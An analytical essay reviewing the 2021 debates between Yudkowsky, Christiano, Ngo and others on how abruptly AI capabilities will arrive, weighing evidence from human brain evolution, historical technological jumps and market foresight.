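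In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo predicted that AI would become better at scientific research than the least able humans before it reached AGI. All humans have general intelligence and similar brains, so it would be strange if AI without much general intelligence surpassed the least able humans but stalled before reaching Einstein's level. Yudkowsky suspected that such AI could not reach even the bottom of the human range. Ngo called that a strong prediction.

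AI systems now score far above that level on most written tests of scientific knowledge. Either the shallow methods Yudkowsky described can do much more than he thought, or training on huge amounts of text has produced some of the general intelligence he thought those methods lacked. But he had allowed that an AI might debate an economics professor competently by rearranging arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science. By his standard, only original discoveries would show that an AI can do science.

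### Understanding that "clicks"

Christiano's version of this argument is that everything in the world is connected, so a mind might go quickly from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything. He wasn't sure the argument had any merit. Yudkowsky said the idea was instead that a mind suddenly acquires the core of generality, which evolution had happened to produce in humans (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He contrasted this with the neural networks of 2021, which in his view memorised many shallow, overlapping patterns and generalised little beyond their data. He wrote that something might exist between the two, but nobody had seen it yet.

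Today's language models look a lot like that intermediate thing. They work across law, medicine and programming and handle many problems that weren't in their training data, but their abilities are still uneven.

A sudden gain in one skill is consistent with Christiano's view, because overall usefulness can still rise steadily if thousands of skills appear suddenly at different times. Yudkowsky's view requires most of them to depend on the same missing piece, so that they arrive together. He thought the step from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-3 could be read that way, since many abilities seemed to appear at once. But GPT-3 was still well short of doing most people's jobs, so the step can also be read as many abilities arriving together at a modest level.

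### Removing the last human

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and AI can do some of it in almost no time. If AI does 90 of the hours, ten remain and the project goes ten times faster. If it does 99, the project goes a hundred times faster. Once AI does the last hour too, only the speed of the machines limits the pace. By this arithmetic, the final steps of automation speed up work far more than the early ones.

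Christiano replied that people would remove a human from the process once the delay outweighed the benefit of the human's better work. By the time the last person left, AI would be able to do that person's part nearly as well, and firms would have been handing over such parts for some time. This seems right where firms are free to choose, but it fails where the law requires a human or where AI can't do the remaining part at all. Yudkowsky thought the argument had little to do with his own view, but he also thought Christiano's answer poorly described how horses disappeared from transport or humans from top-level Go.

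*Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, accepts that AI could have far less impact if it automates almost everything rather than everything. It allows for a few remaining human tasks, but only if they are very limited. It also accepts that fully automated research might have to wait for physical experiments, which would reduce any jump when the last human left.

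Ngo thought human labour generally made thresholds in AI's effects less likely, because people will fill in whatever AI can't do. He suggested that culture was a sharp threshold for early humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky replied in Ngo and Yudkowsky that his own model contained something similar, which was one reason he expected little effect on world output before AGI. People would still do most of the work in each industry, with AI adding a new ability here and there, and the owners would take the profit and attempt nothing more ambitious. In this picture, human labour smooths AI's impact but also keeps it small until an AI can do without that labour.

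## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

Humans are the only known example of general intelligence appearing where there was none before, so anyone forecasting AGI has to decide what human evolution implies about it. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolution. The two species still have very similar genes and brains, yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use only simple tools, such as sticks for catching termites. Yudkowsky thought this was the best available evidence about how general intelligence arrives, but Christiano thought AI would develop differently.

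### A small change with very wide effects

Yudkowsky began with the point that natural selection can spread only a limited number of new gene variants through a species in a few million years. The variants that spread among our ancestors helped them make handaxes and outwit rivals, but also made metallurgy and nuclear physics possible. So a modest set of changes to a chimp-like brain must have brought ability in a huge number of fields at once. He inferred that the space of possible minds contains other steps like this, and that AI developers could come across one before shallower systems had time to spread through the economy.

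Evidence from evolution alone can't support the last part of that inference. The existence of such steps doesn't show how soon developers will reach one, or how much useful AI they will have built by then. Yudkowsky granted that AI's path should look somewhat different because developers, unlike evolution, are aiming at generality. He thought GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, already had a "weirdly shallow" kind of generality. In his view, neither had a chimp's depth, but each was surprisingly broad because training memorises surface patterns much faster than evolution can produce genes.

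Living chimps are also only a stand-in for the common ancestor. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* calls reconstructions of that ancestor speculative, since few African ape fossils survive from the period, and notes that some researchers think it was unlike either chimps or bonobos. Fossils give better evidence about brain size. Early hominins had brains a little larger than a chimp's, and brain volume roughly tripled over the last three million years. Thomas Püschel and colleagues reported in 2024 that much of this growth happened gradually within species, rather than in jumps from one species to the next.

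But gradual growth in brains did not bring gradual growth in power over the world. Yudkowsky imagined a gradualist visiting the Earth 20,000 years ago and pointing out that hominids still ate only what their surroundings offered, and that a handaxe was nothing compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. Christiano had argued earlier in the same conversation that things already looked extraordinary by then. Brains had been growing fast for millions of years and culture building up for hundreds of thousands, so a forecaster who extended those trends would have expected something dramatic within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky doubted that he could have predicted it.

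### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay, Christiano attributed the gap between chimps and humans to a change in what evolution selected for. A chimp's success depends very little on technology, science or passing on culture, so simple changes that would have made chimps far better at those things could go unused for a long time. Once these abilities began to matter for reproductive success, evolution selected for them and they improved quickly. Christiano expected the usefulness of AI to rise more evenly because developers want useful systems from the start, so an AI at the "chimp" stage would already be much more useful than a chimp.

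According to the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument*, Richard Ngo gave the argument that name in 2020. In his post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he complains that such an influential argument had received very little engagement. The argument leaves open whether developers will find every simple change that matters. Evolution tries enormous numbers of small variations but keeps only those that help straight away. Developers can work towards a distant goal, but they try far fewer designs and could miss a simple change for years. However, Christiano's argument depends mainly on what developers are trying to achieve, and doesn't require them to search better than evolution.

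He also made a brief point about probability. On his explanation, a leap in usefulness would happen even if intelligence normally improved smoothly. Suppose someone gives that explanation probability p before considering chimps. The leap then had a probability of at least p on the smooth view and at most 1 on Yudkowsky's, so observing it can multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by at most 1/p. If p is one half, someone who began at 20% for Yudkowsky's view should end no higher than 33%. If p is 10%, the same person could end as high as 71%.

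Yudkowsky thought the essay was explaining away human evolution, the one known case, so that it could keep assuming smooth progress by default. He argued that smooth growth in usefulness is a claim about a particular curve, which the essay never derived. He thought it should have estimated how brains improve under selection and how much ability better brains bring, then worked out what changes when the designer wants usefulness. In his view, Christiano was "asking for a specific miracle", in which AI either missed the core of generality or doubled the economy before finding it.

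The charge is a fair criticism of the essay, but Christiano did offer something closer to a model on 29 September 2021. His best guess was that humans were intelligent enough to foom over a few hundred thousand years, which is about how long evolution takes to improve a brain meaningfully. If our ancestors had accumulated culture much more slowly, a more intelligent successor species would have overtaken them. If an earlier species could have done it faster, it would have taken off first. On this account, the first species to take off does so when its own progress becomes slightly faster than evolution's, and the first self-improving AI would likewise start out making progress only slightly faster than human researchers. He was less sure of this for evolution than for AI, because evolution wasn't aimed at producing anything that fooms.

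### Brain size, elephants and dinosaurs

On 21 September, Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would conclude if the difference between chimps and humans turned out to be mostly brain size. He said that would be a very different world, and that intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same brain and got predictably more intelligence. Christiano guessed that the difference was mostly size, or the number of neurons, together with the routine changes that usually come with size.

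Yudkowsky objected that other animals should then have become intelligent first. An elephant's brain is already several times heavier than a human's, and an elephant could power extra synapses, the connections between neurons, with a much smaller share of its energy. It also wouldn't have the difficulty humans have giving birth to large-headed babies. Large dinosaurs had the same advantage long before. Since none of these animals became intelligent, he concluded that hominids had better algorithms, which made each added synapse more useful.

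Christiano answered that elephants use much of their brains to run big bodies. He also pointed to birds, which do a great deal with small brains that need few resources. Evolution could evidently build such brains, yet most animals don't have them, so he thought it was a mistake to argue that evolution would have done something just because an animal had the resources for it. Yudkowsky thought birds supported his own view, because they are too small to carry big brains, so selection for intelligence had to improve their brains' efficiency and algorithms instead.

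Biologists can now measure some of this. Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Every row below except the whale's uses figures from her group or from Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), who used the same method on birds. The whale's figures come from Mortensen and colleagues (2014), who counted cells under a microscope.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex, or the equivalent in birds |
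|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | about 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3 kg | 37 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 0.09 kg | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 0.02 kg | 1.9 billion |

The elephant is a poor example for Yudkowsky because, despite its size, its cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours. The macaw supports what Christiano said about birds, since it matches a monkey whose brain is four times heavier. The pilot whale is a problem for the view that intelligence depends almost entirely on neuron count, because it has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human if Mortensen's figure is right. But researchers dispute whale counts because the two counting methods can give different results, and whales also have no hands with which to use whatever intelligence they have.

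Dinosaurs provide very little evidence either way. Herculano-Houzel argued in 2023 that *Tyrannosaurus* had as many forebrain neurons as a baboon, and Caspar and colleagues replied in 2024 that the true number was probably far lower. Neurons don't fossilise, so both estimates are extrapolations from skulls and living relatives.

Yudkowsky also said that the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps with planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. Researchers still dispute this. Gabi and colleagues (2016) found that the prefrontal cortex holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Smaers and colleagues (2017) instead measured its volume and found exceptional growth in apes and humans.

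### How far below a human is a chimp?

Christiano had expected chimps to be much less intelligent than a human with a chimp-sized brain would be. He then extended the relationship between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimp's brain, which put the chimp about four standard deviations below the human average, at an IQ of about 40. That gap seemed roughly right to him, so he became more willing to believe that size was the main difference. Yudkowsky said that most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage, so they don't show what a healthy, scaled-down human brain would do.

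Christiano didn't show his calculation in the chat, but it is easy to try. One can assume that human brains average 1,350 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10%, and that a chimp's brain is 390. The predicted gap in intelligence is then the gap in brain size, in standard deviations, multiplied by the correlation between brain size and test scores.

| Correlation | Gap if each cubic centimetre counts equally | Gap if each percentage change counts equally |
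|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

So his figure is reasonable on one choice of scale and about twice too high on the other. In the best large studies, the correlation is nearer 0.2 than 0.4. Nave and colleagues found 0.19 among more than 13,000 people in 2019. The calculation also rests on the assumptions that brain size itself causes the difference in scores and that a relationship measured among humans still holds far outside the human range, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

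### Two different questions

After most of an hour on biology, Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's arguments all concerned dinosaurs and elephants, so they suggested a big improvement in algorithms at some point between dinosaurs and humans, but not that it came after the split from chimps. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require the improvement to have come that late. Since selection works fairly smoothly, he expected 95% of what made hominids special to have been present in their common ancestor with chimps. Christiano asked whether the step from chimps to humans wasn't what they had been discussing. Yudkowsky said he hadn't thought so, and apologised for misreading Cotra's question.

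He then separated two claims. He was very confident that hominids started with algorithms that scaled better than an elephant's. He was less confident, but still fairly sure, that even with those algorithms, larger brains alone wouldn't have been enough, so many gene variants affecting brain circuits must have spread while brains were growing. He said he would put more effort into finding evidence of such variants if it could change people's minds.

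The genetic evidence is mixed. Geneticists have found several genes that exist only in the human line and make the developing cortex produce more neurons, including *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*. These genes show that a small genetic change can have a large effect on a brain, but they work by adding neurons, as Christiano would expect. In 2005 Bruce Lahn's group reported recent selection on two genes linked to brain size, but later studies found no connection between those variants and intelligence. Ancient DNA gives better evidence of recent selection. Akbari and colleagues (2024) found that variants associated today with higher cognitive test scores became more common in western Eurasia over the last ten thousand years. But that is far too late to explain why humans differ from chimps, and each variant has a tiny effect.

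The evolution analogy supports Yudkowsky less if the important innovation came earlier. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Cotra asked why he still expected a major discovery in the future. If evolution found its scalable design long before humans, she argued, the matching event in AI might be the invention of neural networks or of their training method, and the rest might be scaling. A reader replied that she had gone too far, because Yudkowsky still expected some important algorithms to have appeared in the human line. That is a fair reading of the log, but it rests on the second, weaker claim.

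Cotra suggested that Christiano expected big innovations to arrive while a technology still worked poorly, followed by a long period of scaling and routine improvement. She also suggested that each man thought evolution fitted his own view. Yudkowsky proposed a test. If GPT-style systems stopped improving until somebody found a new architecture, that would suggest that humans, too, were more than scaled-up apes. The results so far favour Christiano on this test. Developers have changed their training methods substantially since 2021, above all by rewarding models for reasoning their way to correct answers, but their leading language models still use transformers, the design GPT-3 used.

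### Why intelligence pays so little in most animals

Shulman had worried about the same puzzle as Yudkowsky years before, and he answered it partly with economics. He cited estimates that the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, and about 0.2 for simple manual work. For an animal that has no hands or spends its life grazing, the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.05. Selection for intelligence would then be four to ten times weaker than in humans.

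He admitted that this might not be enough. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human and an orca more than 60 times. Energy use rises with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of body mass, so these animals use 12 to 22 times as much energy as a human. A brain that needs a given amount of energy therefore takes up a share of their total that is smaller by the same factor, which more than makes up for a return four to ten times lower. Dinosaurs are easier to explain if they were cold-blooded and used perhaps a tenth as much energy as a mammal their size.

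The job figures are also weaker than they were. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had over-corrected their data, and they lowered the estimated average correlation with job performance from about 0.5 to 0.3. Doing well at work also isn't the same as leaving more descendants. The numbers therefore only illustrate Shulman's general point, which still holds because a clever grazer can't do much with its cleverness.

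His point about how brains grow is better supported. In rodents, brain mass rises with the 1.6th power of the number of neurons, and in primates with about the 1.1th power. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is about 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only about 13 times as heavy. Signals also travel shorter distances in denser brains. Shulman called this a hardware innovation. It is a special feature of primates, which helps Yudkowsky's case, but it is not a special algorithm. Later counts support the pattern, and the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

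Shulman quoted a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive ability, which means they share only about 6% of their genetic variation. He thought the rest might come from harmful mutations, curiosity, attention and the length of childhood. These factors have rough counterparts in machine learning, where results depend on a model's experience and rewards as well as its size. He leaned towards this view but said nobody had shown it conclusively.

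Culture raises a further difficulty. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, summarised the gradualist view as the claim that human brains only reached the point where culture could accumulate, and culture then built the spaceships. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns that whatever makes modern humans good at culture may not be what started it. Chihuahuas are loyal and harmless compared with wolves, but their ancestors didn't become chihuahuas by having a surplus of loyalty. Similarly, humans may have become good at culture because they already depended on it.

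### Steve Jobs and the missing near-copies

On 28 September Yudkowsky offered another argument, based on differences between individual people. He said that if slightly worse versions of important things usually exist, Steve Jobs should have been able to find someone 90% as good as himself to run Apple, since he could offer almost any salary. Yudkowsky had heard that Jobs looked and failed. A successful founder had told Yudkowsky that he would gladly pay $100 million for someone who could do 80% of what the founder did. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays, hoping to produce people who could do his work, and thought that this had largely failed. If such gaps exist among billions of humans with nearly identical brains, he expected even larger gaps between AI projects.

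Ngo asked for a source on Steve Jobs and noted that Apple's share price looked healthy under Tim Cook. Yudkowsky's source was his memory of a conversation. Christiano said he expected future technology to behave like past technology, and didn't see why that committed him to a view about chief executives.

Shulman's reply was the most useful because it showed that ordinary statistics already lead us to expect a few rare people. If a job requires someone in the top 1% on four unrelated traits, about 80 of the world's eight billion people qualify. If it requires five, the expected number is 0.8, so there may well be nobody. Large markets also magnify small advantages, and skill, fame and money compound over a career. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, added that people who enter a field early often keep their lead over more talented people who come later.

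So human variation doesn't refute gradualism, but it does show that the best people can be well ahead of the rest without a hidden threshold. Shulman expected the same in AI, with leading developers a few months to a few years ahead. AI developers can also hire each other's researchers and copy published methods, whereas nobody could copy Jobs's taste.

### The cheetah investor

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to evolution on 4 November. Yudkowsky compared human intelligence to a corporation that won its whole market without competitors. Christiano agreed that this looked more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own, though he preferred to say that the competitors were tens of millions of years behind. But companies, unlike species, can raise money, hire thousands of people and copy each other.

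Yudkowsky then supposed that brains produce a substance called G, which is worth little until there is a lot of it. A thousand years ago, humans still couldn't outrun cheetahs. Someone investing in speed would have put money into better muscles and tendons, and ignored humans until they were almost ready to build cars. AI investors might similarly fund profitable robots while the line of research that led to AGI got little money.

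Christiano accepted most of the story but thought it compared the wrong things. He likened a faster cheetah to a better robot, but he cared about when AI could replace the people who design robots. Evolution has no equivalent, because human intelligence never improved the methods of natural selection. He expected AI to help with research for years before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could replace the designers sounded like one that was about to end the world or already had.

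Christiano also doubted that better brains become useful only late in evolution. He thought that an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body would beat a real elephant, even without tools, because doing science and moving a body skilfully take similar brains. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether their wider disagreement depended on it. Neither knew enough zoology to settle the question.

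Investors have since behaved more as Christiano expected. They invested heavily in general-purpose language models while those models were still mediocre at most work, so generality attracted investment at a much earlier stage in AI than natural selection favored it in evolution. Yudkowsky could still say that these models are cheetahs and that a different line of AI will lead to AGI. In the debate the next day, he compared his own picture to adding a gear to a machine, after which things start to happen, perhaps slowly at first, rather than turning up a dial by 50% so that everything goes 50% faster.

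## Have important technologies arrived in jumps?

Christiano preferred to argue from the hundreds of cases in the history of technology rather than the single case of human evolution. On 21 September 2021 he suggested that he and Yudkowsky reconcile their views of past technologies before trying to bet on a future one. He expected AI to develop like computers, semiconductors, aircraft, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing, and he took Yudkowsky to expect something like nuclear weapons. He guessed that Yudkowsky himself would say that AI will be like technologies in general, and that this is why to expect a hard takeoff.

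Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI is more like an innovation or like a measure of performance across a whole industry. Christiano accepted the contrast, but thought that innovations turn into industries before they matter much. His reasons were that a first version usually needs a lot of work to become valuable, and that the more valuable a technology might be, the more people are already working on it. He thought deep learning had already become an industry by 2021. Its equivalent of the Wright Flyer was AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and he thought most later inventions improved a model no more than a modest increase in size would.

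Solar panels show the pattern he had in mind. Bell Labs demonstrated a silicon cell in 1954 that turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity, but few buyers outside the space programme could justify the price. Adjusted for inflation, a watt of solar panel capacity cost about $106 in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, a fall of about 12% a year. Many firms contributed, and no single invention accounts for most of the fall.

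Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs pick out industries that have them. Christiano answered that he had looked at every example he could find, and asked for an example of a jump other than nuclear weapons.

### Yudkowsky's examples

The first nuclear reactor is the clearest case of a threshold. Enrico Fermi's group built it in Chicago by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. The behaviour of such a pile depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. While k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Above 1, the reaction grows exponentially until something stops it. Fermi's pile reached about 1.0006 on 2 December 1942. Its k had risen in small steps, but its behaviour changed completely once k passed 1. The pile produced only half a watt that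 day, however, and making plutonium for the bombs of 1945 required enormous new reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

The bomb itself was a much larger jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. That figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. They affected the war within weeks of the first test. However, Grace found no clear evidence that the first bombs were cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. Yudkowsky brought up cost sarcastically, asking whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the bomb too, since somebody could surely draw a graph of destruction per dollar on which it continued the earlier trend.

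Christiano called the bomb more extreme than almost any other technology, though still well short of what Yudkowsky expected from AI. He also thought it no coincidence that the bomb came from the country that spent the most on weapons. His estimate that the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of American munitions spending is slightly high. The project cost about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945, which was about 1% of the roughly $180 billion spent on munitions and about 0.6% of the $296 billion that the Congressional Research Service gives for all American military spending on the war. No private inventor could have raised such a sum, which supports Christiano, but a government produced the largest jump in the history of weapons with a very small part of its budget.

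The Wright Flyer fits Christiano's view better. Its first flight, in December 1903, covered 120 feet in 12 seconds. People had gone from no controlled powered flight to some, but the aeroplane wasn't yet useful for anything. The first scheduled passenger airline opened in 1914 and closed within months. Yudkowsky cited the Flyer anyway because he imagined somebody building a machine that "goes foom", meaning that it rapidly improves itself and doesn't need an industry to improve it.

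Bitcoin was also slow to matter. Cryptographers had proposed digital money for two decades without getting a system to work that needed no central record-keeper. Bitcoin's anonymous inventor started the network in January 2009. In May 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and the total value of all bitcoins first reached $1 trillion in February 2021. The invention was sudden, but its market value took twelve years to build up, and anyone who looked could see the early part of that rise. Bitcoin is therefore better evidence that investors can overlook something than that a technology can become important overnight.

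AlphaFold 2 is a stronger example. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and each prediction gets a score out of 100. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score had stayed between about 30 and 40 for a decade. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Biologists were using it widely within a year, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for some 200 million proteins. A university group built a slightly less accurate rival, but published it in 2021, after DeepMind had described its approach. Christiano's argument requires a close competitor that comes before the leader, and this one came after. Still, AlphaFold 2 changed one branch of biology, and any effect on the world economy is too small to see.

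### Counting the jumps

Examples chosen by either side can't show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* aimed to find out, so that people forecasting AI could start from that frequency and then adjust for what they know about AI itself. Researchers worked on it from at least 2015 to 2019, and Katja Grace's post reports the results.

They collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, some from a bounty the group offered, and some from searching Google Images for steep graphs. They then looked for historical data on a relevant measure. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, the measure could be the amount one worker cleaned in a day or the cost of cleaning it.

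The group again measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of schedule. The group called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

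Among about 38 trends, ten events passed both tests.

| Event | Measure | Size of the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week to some hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Restored the link after the first cable failed |
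| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly double |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to TNT | About 2 to 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 14 hours to 24 minutes, Moscow to New York |
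| The ceramic superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | Above 90 kelvin, from a record near 30 a year earlier |

The size of a jump depends on the shape of the trend before it. The figure for explosives rose from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years, which is two doublings, or 500 years for each. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, so the bomb represented some 5,600 years of progress if the old trend was exponential, and three million years if it was a straight line. The bomb was a large jump either way, but whether the *Great Eastern* was one depends on the trend chosen. The ship was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially. Warships had been growing faster than that, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and Grace puts the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead of this curve.

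Several of the ten jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold on a different measure from the one that jumped. The Wright Flyer flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of a good liner, but couldn't fly nearly as far as the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes then became steadily faster and flew further. When one had the range to cross, sixteen years of improvements in speed appeared in the transatlantic record at once. Someone could have foreseen this by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not by tracking Atlantic crossings alone. This partly fits both men's expectations, because steady improvement produced a sudden change in what people could do.

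### What the count is worth

Of the trends, 32% contained at least one large, robust jump. This is weak evidence about technology in general, because the researchers had gone looking for jumps. AI Impacts warns that its cases are probably heavily skewed toward them, and Grace treats the 32% as at most an upper bound. Even so, she came away thinking jumps were more common than she had believed.

The choice of measures matters as much as the choice of cases. Counting smaller and less certain jumps, trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. The German army seems to have wanted the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and the *Great Eastern* lost money for years. This evidence supports Christiano's view that progress is most likely to be smooth in measures that many people are paying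 to improve. But 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. A jump is therefore a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes the study less informative about AI. A hundred-year jump is only a fourfold improvement if a measure doubles every 50 years, but if it doubles every year, the factor is 2 to the power of 100, or about a million trillion trillion. An AI whose ability had been doubling yearly could improve a hundredfold overnight and still be less than seven years ahead of its trend, too little to count even as a moderate jump in the study. Yet a jump of that size could easily decide who wins a conflict, so the absence of hundred-year jumps in a fast-moving field is no reason to worry less about Yudkowsky's scenario.

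A later study, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After a review of each one, it judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps were "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies. The study guessed that a third of those would survive closer examination, so that roughly one technology in ten has a large and robust jump. It raised the probability that AI is such a technology to 30% and, if it is, put the chance of a jump at 2% per year. Together, these estimates give about a 5% chance of such a jump in AI in any given decade.

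One person made all these judgments quickly, and some are hard to compare with the debate about AI. The list includes the take-off of the petroleum industry after 1850 as a big jump, but a jump in how much oil people used needn't mean a jump in how well they could light or heat a house. One reader of *a prior for technological discontinuities* objected more fundamentally that a researcher with enough archives and hindsight can find a smooth curve behind nearly anything, including a pandemic. The reader thought it better to ask whether the people affected had time to react, since advances in shipbuilding that may have been smooth in Europe didn't look smooth to the Aztecs.

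Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined the group discussion, accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump somewhere in a technology's whole history. He gave a much lower chance to the jump in AI under debate, because it would have to come near human-level ability, in a field where many people have already worked for decades, and be far larger than most jumps on the list. He also couldn't identify anything likely to cause it, whereas he thought people could have foreseen the jumps from nuclear physics and spaceflight.

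### Why nobody profited earlier

Christiano had an economic explanation for the smoothness he saw in history. If an AGI project is valuable today, somebody could have made money six months ago from a version worth half as much. Suppose the final system is worth $10 trillion and the value of the best available system doubles every six months. Then the best system is worth $5 trillion six months earlier and about $10 billion five years earlier. Investors would have been making large profits, and competing to build the next version, for years before the final system arrived.

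For this to work, half the value has to be available before the whole, somebody has to know it is there, and they have to be able to pay for it. The atomic bomb fails the first condition because half the critical mass of uranium doesn't produce half the explosion, so no government could have bought a weaker bomb of the same kind six months earlier. Bitcoin fails the second because almost nobody in 2009 saw a reason to take part, though almost anyone could have afforded to.

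Yudkowsky attacked the second condition, saying that Christiano was describing a world without "secrets", a term he took from the investor Peter Thiel. Rob Bensinger explained a secret as important information that is undiscovered or not widely known, and that gives an edge to whoever has it. Bensinger asked whether the Wright brothers had known one. He guessed Christiano would answer that everyone knew where the treasure was, and also knew that it wouldn't make them rich. Yudkowsky similarly guessed that Christiano would allow a secret only where the industry was tiny and the invention nearly worthless at first.

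The Wrights' history partly supports each side. The American government had given Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aeroplane. The Wrights, who had spent about $1,000, flew nine days after Langley's machine fell into the Potomac on its last attempt. They succeeded because they worked out how to control an aircraft in the air and measured the lift of many wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. So two people with better ideas beat a competitor with far more money. But Langley's budget was tiny compared with what companies were spending on AI by 2021, and no commercial industry was trying to build aeroplanes.

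Christiano based his view on two claims, that good technology takes a lot of work and that high returns attract a lot of workers. He said either could be enough to support it. Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work, but he thought the conclusion needed further premises. These included, for example, that AGI costs $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys large benefits because there are no big thresholds. He added that core research teams often stop getting better once they grow beyond about 50 people.

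Holden Karnofsky thought Thiel's record might help settle whether such secrets exist. Thiel had done extremely well as an investor, but he had also backed many companies that promised to transform some physical industry, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close. If Karnofsky gave Yudkowsky's kind of jump a probability above 5% because it depended on unknown facts about the world, he didn't see how to avoid giving the same probability to every start-up with a plausible story. His only answer was that general intelligence was different, which he didn't find satisfying.

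### Late markets

Yudkowsky also doubted that investors act early enough. While he and Christiano were talking on 20 September, stock markets were falling on news about Evergrande, a Chinese property developer with enormous debts. Yudkowsky had read about its troubles several weeks earlier, and he argued that share prices should have begun to fall then if well-informed investors smooth everything out. He thought prices should also have reacted sooner to Covid and to the 2008 mortgage crisis. Buying a share is far easier than entering the semiconductor industry, so he expected even less foresight about AI.

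The next day Christiano posted figures showing that the market had fallen by 1.5% since Friday's close, after drifting down by 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% move was close to noise, and said he had meant the wider swings among companies connected with Evergrande. Evergrande's own shares are weak evidence for his point. They had already lost more than 80% of their value that year, so investors who followed the company had clearly noticed its problems.

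Covid is a better example. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, the main American share index reached a record high on 19 February, and it then lost a third of its value in less than five weeks. But investors were only a few weeks late. Christiano's argument allows for mistakes of that length, because he expected profitable AI systems to exist for years before the decisive one. An efficient market can also fall suddenly on surprising news, so sudden falls don't by themselves show a lack of foresight. A technology that investors ignored for years, when they could have made a fortune from it, would weaken his case, and Bitcoin is much closer to that than Evergrande is.

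### Why should a first version be weak?

In the transcript *More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Bensinger imagined AGI arriving through an algorithm, unlike existing ones, that could do science as well as a human without much computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the world, and he didn't see how the low impact of past innovations bore on that question. Ajeya Cotra answered by pointing to Christiano's pattern, in which prototypes such as the Wright Flyer and GPT-1 are weak and the technology matters only after a lot of investment.

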